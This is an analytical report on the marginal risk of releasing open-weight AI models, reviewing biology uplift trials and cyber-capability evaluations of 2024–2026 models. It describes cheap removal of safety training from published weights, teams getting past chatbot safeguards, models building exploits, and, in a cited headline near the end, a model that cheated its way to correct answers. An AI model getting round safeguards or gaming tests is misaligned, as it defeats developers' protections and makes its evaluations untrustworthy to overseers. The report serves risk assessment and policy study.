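- The risk differs in size between models with published weights and closed ones.
- The risk is greater than that from other technologies, such as search engines, and from smaller AI models.
- The risk comes from future releases, over and above models that people can already download. This matters most for a policy of restricting weights, since nobody can recall the existing copies.

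These conditions set three baselines, and a risk had to exceed all of them. The NTIA said the purpose was to avoid treating open models more strictly than other systems with a similar balance of risks and benefits. It added that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model.

The NTIA found that no current model, open or closed, gave people more help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons than information already on the internet. It did not rule out that future models would, especially any trained on confidential data. It found the marginal risk for cyberattacks unclear, and thought that help with phishing and similar deception might be the most significant near-term danger.

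The evidence was strongest for sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented, which people were already making with open models. Restricting the large models that the executive order covered would not have addressed this harm, because the image generators involved were well below the order's size threshold. Closed models were also misused this way, and the NTIA noted that the fake images of the singer Taylor Swift that spread in early 2024 came from one.

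The NTIA concluded that the evidence could not show that restrictions were warranted, or that they never would be. It recommended that the government monitor open models and not restrict them for the time being. It gave several reasons:

- A ban would stop some of the research needed to measure the risks.
- Investment and skilled people might move to countries with looser rules, and those countries could publish similar models anyway.
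- For many harms, action further along the chain, such as better email filters or controls on dangerous materials, might work better than control over weights.

The NTIA acknowledged that monitoring would require public money, burden companies, and leave open models in the hands of rival states and criminals in the meantime. The government also lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks properly.

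Under the recommended system, the government would first collect evidence through audits and research, and choose warning signs and thresholds for each risk. It would then compare the evidence with the thresholds. Finally, it would act, possibly by restricting weights, if the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits.

The NTIA also wanted officials to track the "policymaking runway", its term for the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading closed model and its arrival in an open one. A restriction works best before an open model has the capability, so officials can use tests on closed models to anticipate what open models will soon be able to do. This helps only if they can act within that time, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* the best closed models are now less than a year ahead of open ones on prominent tests.

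The NTIA's recommendation depends on a rule about the burden of proof as well as on the evidence. The NTIA wrote that restrictions on access "should require significant evidence of risk". Seger and colleagues had wanted developers to assume that the next generation of models could be dangerous. Someone who accepted that assumption could have read the same findings and recommended a pause.

### How analysts used marginal risk in 2025 and 2026

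In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), its researchers wrote that they gave more weight than in earlier releases to "differential harm", the change in malicious capability relative to existing technology, because they could do little once the weights were public. They trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, then compared it with closed models and with three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. They did not give the Chinese models the same malicious training, though an attacker could, so the comparison probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to those models than it was, which is a cautious error for a developer to make.

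*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss scored 1.2 percentage points below a leading closed OpenAI model on one test of practical biology, and that other leading open models did about as well. By that measure, the release added little. But the best models on the test were within five points of OpenAI's estimate of a human expert's score, so models can score close together and all be highly capable. The test measured what models can answer, not how many more people would succeed in causing harm.

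*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), by Murray, Quarks and colleagues, came closer to the formula. Murray works at SaferAI, which studies AI risk management. For each of nine kinds of cyberattack, the paper estimates the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does. Multiplying these gives an expected yearly loss in money.

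Murray and colleagues first estimated these numbers for attackers who use little or no AI, drawing on threat reports, past cases and expert review. They then estimated how the numbers would change if attackers had an AI with a given score on two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench. For one kind of attack, nine security specialists gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. For the others, language models gave the estimates in place of experts, and one human specialist looked for implausible answers. A computer then drew many random values from each range to produce a spread of possible losses.

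In the models, the AI systems of the time raised the expected loss in seven of the nine cases. The specialists' estimates varied most for numbers without an upper limit, such as the number of attackers, and their disagreement grew as the tasks got harder. It was therefore widest for the more capable systems, the ones people in the dispute worry about. The language models' estimates of added harm tended to be lower than the humans' and more certain. Murray and colleagues advised against using the exact figures for decisions, but hoped that publishing them would show experts where they disagree.

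Their figures also include harm from closed models and from open models that people already have, because they compare a world with AI to a world almost without it. A publisher needs to know how much risk one more release would add. To estimate that, an analyst would have to rerun the risk models with a baseline in which attackers already use those systems.

In the framework by Tse and colleagues, a model's marginal risk determines how much scrutiny it needs. A model that surpasses the best closed models would get the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. A model that matches them would get standard evaluations, and one well below them would get lighter checks. The developer then places the model in a green zone for full release, a yellow zone for restricted or gradual release, or a red zone for suspended release.

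Besides using comparison, Tse and colleagues ask developers to test what a skilled attacker could do with the weights after removing the safeguards, and to stop if a model crosses fixed red lines for dangers such as biological weapons. They also distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced organisations, since a threshold should depend on who can realistically use a model's capabilities.

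The rule about lighter checks deserves some scepticism, because a model that trails the best closed systems can still be the most capable one that anybody can download, and so might add considerable risk. Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind the framework, would also benefit from lighter checks whenever its own models trail. However, Tse and colleagues say that Z.AI let vetted security partners test its GLM-5.3 model before it offered wider access and finally released the weights, which is more cautious than publishing them immediately.

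A series of releases can also add up to a large risk even when each one passes a marginal-risk assessment. Each published model becomes part of the baseline for the next, so each release may appear to add almost no risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of this, and Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review the combined effect.

### Why most evaluations lack a proper baseline

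Tse and colleagues write that most evaluations still fail to compare models systematically with existing tools and closed models, citing the 2025 edition of the international safety report rather than a new count. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper and colleagues (2026) also say it is unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones, and cite a paper by Kapoor and colleagues from two years earlier. The evidence for "most" is therefore somewhat old, but neither group points to newer work that fills the gap.

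One cause is that evaluators usually test for dangerous capability rather than marginal risk. Murray and colleagues describe the common practice as checking whether a model reaches a fixed level of dangerous capability and adding safeguards if it does. This doesn't require an estimate of harm, so it needs no baseline. It is a reasonable way to notice danger early, but we can't infer from a score on a hacking test how many attacks would have happened anyway.

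Proper baselines also take more work. An analyst needs to know how much misuse already occurs and which tools the people responsible use. Victims often do not report misuse, and developers have no records of how private copies are used. To find out whether a model helps someone, researchers need a comparison group that attempts the same task with other tools, as in the biology trials. A fair comparison with closed models must include the ways people get around their safeguards, and one with other open models must allow attackers to retrain those as well.

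Timing also makes marginal risk hard to estimate. The NTIA observed that most research examines models that are already public, so it can provide a baseline but relatively little evidence about what a future model would add. A developer can test a new model before release, but only against the rivals available at the time, and a competitor may release something better a month later.

Finally, the developers best placed to estimate marginal risk have little reason to, because a developer who wants to publish gains nothing from evidence that the release would add harm. Kapoor and colleagues recommended in 2024 that governments fund research on these risks and keep it independent of developers' interests.

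## What have the biology experiments found?

Researchers have tried harder in biology than in any other field to measure uplift, which is how much using a model improves a person's performance at a harmful task. In an uplift trial, researchers give one group a model and another group only ordinary tools, usually the internet, and compare the results. They don't publish the dangerous details of the tasks, so outsiders can't check all of the scoring.

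### The 2023 exercise and its missing comparison group

Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, tested what happens when someone removes the safeguards from an open-weight model. They recruited 17 people around Boston, from complete beginners to biology graduate students. Each participant spent one to three hours trying to find out how to obtain a virus that had once caused a pandemic, and was told to make the malicious purpose obvious. Participants could search the web, and they questioned two versions of Llama 2, then the largest model with public weights. One was Meta's own version, and the other was a copy that outside developers had retrained to ignore its safety training.

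Meta's version refused almost every openly malicious request, while the altered copy nearly always tried to help. Gopal and colleagues checked the conversations against their own list of the information a person would need. No participant found everything on the list, though one came very close. All but one of the participants said the altered copy was much more helpful. Making it cost about $200, while renting the computing to train the original would have cost roughly $3 million to $6 million.

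This is good evidence that people can cheaply remove safeguards from published weights. Gopal and colleagues also concluded that publishing future, more capable models would give many more people the means to acquire biological weapons. Their experiment could not support that conclusion because it had no group that used only the internet. It compared a model that refuses with one that answers, but someone who gets a refusal can still use a search engine.

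A pseudonymous writer, 1a3orn, made this objection in *Propaganda or Science* (2023), a post on LessWrong, a forum where many people concerned about AI risk write. 1a3orn also checked every citation about biological weapons in a 2023 paper by Seger and colleagues, which argued for withholding some models. The experimental evidence came from one classroom exercise, in which students asked chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. That exercise had no search-only group either. Much of the remaining support came from Anthropic's summaries of tests whose data nobody outside the company could see.

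1a3orn proposed that evidence against open models should show both that a model provides information people cannot easily get elsewhere and that a lack of information is what stops them from making a weapon. For example, the main obstacle to building an atomic bomb is probably getting refined uranium, so censoring physics textbooks would achieve little. If practical skill or materials are the main obstacle in biology, even a model that is an excellent tutor removes only a small part of the difficulty.

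The post was less fair about motives and about what Seger and colleagues had recommended. 1a3orn suspected that Open Philanthropy, which had funded much of this work, wanted studies that would justify a ban. Readers replied that Seger and colleagues had explicitly said they were not claiming that existing models were too dangerous to publish.

One of Gopal's co-authors conceded in the discussion that a search-only group would have made the work considerably more rigorous, and that the paper did not establish that the open models of 2023 significantly increased the risk from non-experts. The co-author still defended the claim about future models, arguing that people use a language model as a cheap expert tutor and not only to look things up. The co-author also asked whether those who were sure that models could not help terrorists would bet that models would do almost nothing for drug research.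 1a3orn replied that an attacker could ask another model most of the useful questions in an innocent form. The two arguments are compatible, because models may come to help attackers a great deal and closed models may provide most of the same help.

### The controlled trials of early 2024

RAND, an American research institute, ran a trial with an internet-only group. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes 15 teams, most of which planned an attack in one of four scenarios. Every team had internet access, and in each scenario one team also had a chatbot and another had a different chatbot. Specialists scored the plans on a nine-point scale.

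Teams with the first chatbot scored 0.12 points higher on average than teams with only the internet, and teams with the second scored 0.56 points lower. Neither difference was statistically significant, so chance could easily have produced either one. The specialists did not think any plan was likely to succeed.

Partway through, Mouton and colleagues noticed that some teams could not get past the chatbots' safeguards, so they added a team skilled at doing so. It scored highest, at almost double the score of comparable teams. Its members were also good at interpreting academic papers, and Mouton and colleagues concluded that the make-up of a team mattered more than access to a chatbot. That may be right, but one extra team is not enough to separate the effect of skill at defeating safeguards from that of other skills. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can have the safeguards removed,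 so the results from the ordinary teams are a poor guide to open models.

The trial in OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) was larger, with 100 participants. Half were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and half were students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly gave half of each group the internet alone and the other half the internet and GPT-4. The biologists assigned GPT-4 received a special version that did not refuse dangerous requests. Everyone had five hours to write answers to five research tasks. Outside specialists marked the answers out of ten without knowing who had used GPT-4.

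| Average gain from GPT-4, out of 10 | Biologists | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

OpenAI found none of these gains statistically significant and concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift". It acknowledged that a trial of 100 people could detect only very large effects.

Only the biologists had the version without refusals, so their larger gain does not show that models help experts more than students. Their result is more relevant to the dispute over weights, because removing the safeguards from an open model produces something closer to the version they used.

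Critics argued that OpenAI had set the standard for significance too high. According to Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, OpenAI applied a statistical correction, and the results would have been significant without it. Researchers use such corrections when they make many comparisons, because a few differences will look significant by chance. OpenAI had a reason to use one, since it compared two groups on five tasks and several measures. But a correction also makes it easier to miss a real effect, which was already a risk in such a small trial.

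In a drug trial, people most fear approving a medicine that does nothing, but someone testing for a danger may be more afraid of missing a real one. OpenAI warned against relying only on statistical significance and said that nobody yet knew how large a gain would matter in practice.

Walsh also pointed out that participants who missed an early step got no marks for later steps, even correct ones, so a nearly complete answer could score about as badly as an empty one. He thought both organisations had overstated their findings. RAND had announced that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack, but both trials tested only whether people could gather information or write a plan.

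### The Virology Capabilities Test and Anthropic's trials

In 2025, researchers published the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, report that the best model answered 43.8% correctly, compared with 22.1% for virologists answering questions in their own specialities. The test compares models with experts rather than comparing people who have a model with people who don't, so it cannot measure uplift. Still, the results made it harder to argue that models only repeat what any beginner could find.

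Anthropic used uplift trials to decide how to release Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In the main trial, small groups wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the document Anthropic published with the model, people with only the internet scored 25% on average, and people who also had Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic had ruled out that its earlier models would substantially help people with basic technical training, but it said it could no longer rule this out for Opus 4. Although it had not established that the model was that dangerous, it released Opus 4 with stricter protections, including filters for dangerous requests and tighter security for the weights.

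Anthropic had thus accepted the rule Seger and colleagues had proposed for publishers of open models, that a developer should act cautiously unless it can show a model is safe. The protections Anthropic chose depend on control of the model, which a developer gives up by publishing the weights.

Anthropic's results also suggest that its 2023 forecast of a serious danger within two to three years was roughly right about written plans. That evidence would be stronger if someone else had produced it, because Anthropic made the forecast, designed the trial and set the threshold. However, even the best plan in a trial that Anthropic described in March 2025 contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

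### The laboratory trials

A person who can write a good plan may still be unable to carry it out. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Romero-Severson and colleagues asked beginners to perform a common research procedure, some with an AI system and the internet and others with the internet alone. The AI group tended to do better, but only ten people took part, so the experiment was mainly a test of the study design.

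Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger version between June and August 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' filters for dangerous requests switched off. Participants worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They attempted five tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus, without written procedures or help from staff. Staff judged the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

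The main outcome, which Hong and colleagues had fixed in advance, was completion of the three central tasks. Only nine people managed it.

| Share completing the three central tasks | Internet only | AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by specialists and experienced forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

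The AI group did slightly worse, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Almost everyone had expected the tasks to be easier and the models to help more. Because so few people succeeded, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance if AI had tripled them.

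The partial results favoured AI. Its users had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks and completed more of the intermediate steps at 21 of the 22 points that Hong and colleagues checked. The clearest gain was in growing cells. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and they did so about six days sooner on average. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance overall, but it was significant among participants who attended nearly every session.

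After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 times, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times. They put the probability that AI helped at all at about 85%.

Supporters of open models can quote the main outcome, and opponents the later estimate of 1.4. Hong and colleagues chose the main outcome beforehand, so it is better protected against researchers picking a favourable analysis, but the later estimate uses far more of the data. Together, the two results make a very large effect unlikely for beginners using mid-2025 models, though a modest one is still possible.

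Hong and colleagues simplified some tasks and supplied the laboratory and materials, so they could not test whether AI helps someone set up a laboratory or complete a whole project. They also warned against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, since models and users would both improve. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, helped fund the study and had a representative on its advisory board, though Hong and colleagues say funders had no authority over the design.

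### Other trials in 2026

Other 2026 trials have tested people on computer-based work. Scale Labs, part of the AI data company Scale AI, worked with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and university researchers to test non-experts on eight sets of biology tasks. Chan and colleagues report that non-experts with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and that the group with AI beat trained experts on several sets.

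Anthropic also tested biologists with doctorates before releasing its Mythos Preview model in 2026. When planning for a catastrophic scenario, they scored 0.64 out of 1 with the model and 0.37 with only the internet. The difference was statistically significant, but none of the plans was fully workable.

Some researchers think that the laboratory trials understate the danger. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis according to which people exaggerate the importance of hands-on skill, and current models can give accurate guidance through a difficult virology procedure. Only another laboratory trial could test whether beginners can follow that guidance successfully. As of early October 2026, nobody seems to have published such a trial with 2026 models, or any laboratory trial with experienced biologists, who may be the first people AI brings to a dangerous level of ability.

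### Why test scores rose while laboratory uplift stayed uncertain

Experts wrote the questions in the knowledge tests in technical language, whereas a beginner in a laboratory has to work out what to ask and notice when the answer is wrong. In the study by Scale Labs and its partners, people using AI did worse than the AI models did alone, so they did not get all the useful information the models could provide. Something similar probably happened in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues found that 40% of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work, and that people who used the models more were not measurably more successful.

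In one task the models often recommended the wrong materials, so the AI group got its first requests right only about as often as the other group, though it submitted them sooner. Over the eight weeks, the AI users became less convinced that the models were helping, while the people without AI became more convinced that models would have helped them.

Some laboratory skills are hard to learn from text. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model. This may change as models get better at interpreting video or directing laboratory robots. Chan and colleagues describe experiments in which a robot carried out a laboratory procedure using instructions written by an OpenAI model.

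Part of the difference is statistical. A test with hundreds of questions gives a fairly precise score in an afternoon, while a laboratory trial takes months and, with nine successes among 153 people, gives a very imprecise estimate. Uplift in the laboratory may therefore have risen undetectably along with the test scores. Alternatively, models could keep improving on written questions without removing the practical obstacles. Developers had already released newer models by the time Hong and colleagues published.

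### Why uplift is not the marginal risk of publishing weights

Apart from Gopal and colleagues, the experimenters whose models are known mostly tested closed ones, and they compared people with and without AI. Someone deciding whether to publish a model needs a baseline that includes the closed and open models people can already use.

As an invented example, suppose that 5% of beginners succeed at some dangerous task with only the internet, 8% with closed models whose safeguards they partly get around, 9% with the best existing open model with its safeguards removed, and 10% with a new open model. In a trial against the internet alone, the new model would double the success rate, but publishing it would add only one percentage point for people willing to use the older open model.

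Better safeguards on closed models would increase the marginal risk of publishing weights. If closed models raised the success rate only to 5.5%, and existing open models raised it only to 6%, publishing the same new model would add four percentage points. In the study by Scale Labs and its partners, refusals did not seem to keep participants from most of the relevant information. That is a safety concern for closed models, but it also means that a published model without safeguards would have added less to what those participants could do.

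Success rates also don't measure how many people try. Publishing weights might encourage more attempts, because users don't have to fear that a company is monitoring them. Experiments that assign volunteers to a laboratory can't measure this effect. The danger also depends on whom the tools help most, as Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* argues. A small gain for a trained team with a laboratory could matter more than a large gain for a lone beginner with no realistic way to finish the work.

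Some analysts try to bridge the gap with a multiplier. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose estimating the expected harm when a model is available through a public API, then adjusting it for other ways of releasing the model:

**Harm under a given form of release = multiplier × harm with public API access**

The multiplier is 1 for a public API, lower for restricted access and possibly above 1 for open weights. If it were 1.5 for open weights, publishing them would cause 50% more harm than offering the model through a public API.

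Anterola and colleagues chose illustrative multipliers for their model of cyberattacks, and admitted that the evidence for these was weaker than for any other part of the model. For biology, they found too little evidence to set any numerical threshold.

A trial that came closer to measuring marginal risk would need at least four groups, one with only the internet, one that also had a closed model with its normal safeguards, one with the best existing open model without safeguards, and one with the new model without safeguards. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open models, but not the people using them. Developers who filter biology out of their training data could add a group with a filtered model. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people for two groups and still saw too few successes, so a trial with four or five groups would probably need several hundred participants or much easier tasks.

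## How far do open models trail closed ones in cyber capability?

Evaluators can compare models' cyber capabilities without recruiting volunteers, because a model can attempt a whole hacking task alone and a computer can check whether it succeeded. They can therefore test a new open-weight model against closed ones within weeks of its release. These tests measure the capability gap, which is the time lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones.

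### Measuring a gap in months

The simplest way to measure the lag is to give an open model and a series of closed models the same tasks, find the closed model that did about as well as the open one, and count the months between their releases. Z.AI published GLM-5.2 in June 2026. If it performs like Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which came out in February, it trails by four months.

The gap matters mainly because defenders can use the best closed models before attackers have an equally capable open model. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which could build complete exploits (working attacks on software flaws) without human help, and gave it only to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), written for Anthropic, reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical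 software. But someone still has to fix each flaw, and users have to install the fix. Organisations outside such a programme also have less time to prepare, so a gap of four months can give much less than four months of protection.

GLM-5.2's results show how long open developers took to reach the closed models of February, but they can't be used to predict how long the closed models of June will stay ahead. AISI warned in July that its results did not predict whether open models would reproduce the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The amount of progress made in a month also varies, so if closed models start to improve faster, open models can trail by fewer months and still be further behind in ability.

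AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses a more elaborate method to combine many tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) applies item response theory, a technique from exam research. Each model i has one level of ability, θᵢ, and each task j has one level of difficulty, δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is:

**pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))**

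CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the results. A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. Every 400 points of ability multiply the odds of success by ten, so if one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points higher should solve it about 91% of the time. This lets CAISI compare models that took partly different tests. However, each model gets a single score for all its hacking skills, so the score can hide that a model is excellent at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them.

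### GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro

AISI reported in July 2026 that leading open models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months in cyber capability. For open models released between January and September 2025, it had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months.

Part of the evidence came from 70 narrow tasks, each testing one skill, such as breaking into a website or working out what a compiled program does. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, models four months older than it, on tasks from beginner to expert level. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

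AISI also used cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to attack from beginning to end. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and had not been among the best closed models for hacking. AISI's upper figure of seven months therefore fits GLM-5.2, but it probably understates V4-Pro's lag on long attacks.

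AISI gives the ranges less weight because it has only a few of them. It also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it cannot sustain a long plan. The gap has probably narrowed, but the exact amount is uncertain because the 2025 figures come from internal tests and the 2026 figures from two models. CAISI found a wide gap in 2025. DeepSeek's V3.1 scored 40% on the hacking tasks in Cybench, while GPT-5 scored 74%, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*.

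CAISI agreed with AISI about GLM-5.2, finding its cyber capability similar to that of Opus 4.6. Its overall capability was closer to that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, so it trailed by about six months in general and four in hacking. It was far behind the strongest closed models of the time on hacking tests, but not on every test:

| CAISI's results, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
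|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building exploits) | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles) | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 92.9% |

All four models do so well on the science questions that the test barely distinguishes them. Someone could therefore argue that the gap has closed by citing a test like this one, or that it is huge by citing ExploitBench.

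Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built ExploitBench from 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model has to turn each flaw it is given into an attack. It earns credit for each milestone, from crashing the program to the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker likes.

Open models were also much cheaper to run. AISI calculated that, at advertised prices, one long attempt at a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker with a fixed budget could make many more attempts with V4-Pro, though extra attempts would not help with a step the model can never complete.

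### Kimi K3

AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together before Moonshot AI published its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it more capable than GLM-5.2 but far less capable than the best closed models. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. It never achieved the most serious outcome on any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable closed models did so on an average of 20.

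Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. AISI reported that Mythos Preview had been the first model to do that, in three of ten attempts. Measured by the first complete attack, Kimi K3, released in July, was about three months behind Mythos Preview. But it had not caught up in reliability, since Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and the best closed models had by then completed the range in six or seven of ten attempts.

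The institutes called the assessment preliminary. Because of how Moonshot's model was hosted, they could run only some of their tests, and their estimate of its overall cyber ability is based on ExploitBench alone.

### GLM-5.3

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and delayed releasing the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.AI's page, *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws in code, compared with 83.8% for Anthropic's best model. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Anthropic's model 78.0%. Z.AI's page calls the Anthropic model Fable 5, but Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, call it Mythos 5, a version of Fable 5 without the cyber safeguards. They also reported that nobody had independently verified Z.AI's results.

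There was some reason to doubt Z.AI's claims about its own models. It had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test that the model could not have seen in training. But Z.AI also published results in which GLM-5.3 did worse than its rivals. In a timed test of building exploits, GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while Anthropic's model completed 181 and 247, so the closed model gained more from the extra time.

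Some observers thought the alarm about open models was premature. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, pointed out that Kimi K3 had produced no complete exploits on ExploitBench.

That was a good argument about Kimi K3, but it did not hold for GLM-5.3. In late September, Fasano and colleagues reported that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that chance could easily produce. On Anthropic's own test of 100 harder tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 failed on all 100. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, Mythos Preview succeeded on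 6%, and two other open models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, succeeded on none.

Anthropic's researchers also worked with GLM-5.3 on real software in isolated systems. In one session, it found several previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read files on a visitor's computer. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, turned two publicly known flaws into a working exploit in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention and at a cost of $20.40. These are single demonstrations by experts, so they don't establish how often the models would succeed for someone else. The second still matters for the head start, because many users take longer than a day to install a fix after a flaw becomes public.

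Anthropic was testing a competitor's model, and it would benefit from a frightening result for an open model. It sells access to closed models, and Tom's Hardware notes that it was preparing to sell shares to the public and calling for more regulation. Z.AI also benefits when GLM-5.3 looks powerful, so the two companies' agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. CAISI has no product to sell, but it belongs to a government that wants American models to lead.

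### Near parity and a four-month lead

In its own assessment of GLM-5.3, published on 17 September, CAISI rated it the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far, around four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Anthropic's finding of near parity is compatible with that gap, because it compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, which was already four months old when Z.AI announced GLM-5.3. By then Anthropic had Mythos 5, and GLM-5.3 was well behind it on Z.AI's own figures.

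The ExploitBench scores are also consistent with this reading. Z.AI scored GLM-5.3 at 54.4%, and CAISI had earlier scored Mythos Preview at 57.2%. The two evaluations used different settings, and Z.AI's way of combining three sets of results probably raised GLM-5.3's score, so the small gap is only suggestive evidence.

| Tester | Test | GLM-5.3 | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fasano and colleagues | Complete exploits on ExploitBench, 410 attempts | 50 | 56 (Mythos Preview) |
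| Z.AI | Milestones reached on ExploitBench | 54.4% | 78.0% (Mythos 5) |
| Z.AI | Finding known flaws on CyberGym | 84.5% | 83.8% (Mythos 5) |
| Z.AI | Exploits built within six hours | 130 | 247 (Mythos 5) |

Counting successful attempts also doesn't measure how many different flaws a model can exploit. Two models with 50 successes each would differ a great deal if one had exploited the same five flaws repeatedly and the other had exploited 25 different ones. In May, Anthropic had counted flaws instead, and reported that Mythos Preview could fully exploit 21 of the 41.

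CAISI's figures do not suggest that the gap shrank over the summer, since it also found GLM-5.2 level with a model four months older. GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's ExploitBench score in two months, which was apparently just enough to keep pace with closed models. Z.AI says the gain came entirely from further training of the same base model, and that hacking ability grew faster than it had expected. Other organisations with enough computing power could try further training on weights that are already public, so a test at release may underestimate what an open model can eventually do.

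### Long attacks and memorised code

Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, published a further test of GLM-5.3 in October. Each of its 13 scenarios required the model to plan and carry out an attack in several dependent stages. GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, and Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that another leading closed model completed all 12 of its scenarios. The scenario sets differed, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

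Like AISI's ranges, Irregular's scenarios thus suggest that open models are further behind in long attacks than in short tasks. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) adds that GLM-5.3's results resembled a pattern Irregular had first seen in GPT-5.2, a model eight months older. Irregular did not present those eight months as a measure of the gap, and they would be a rough one.

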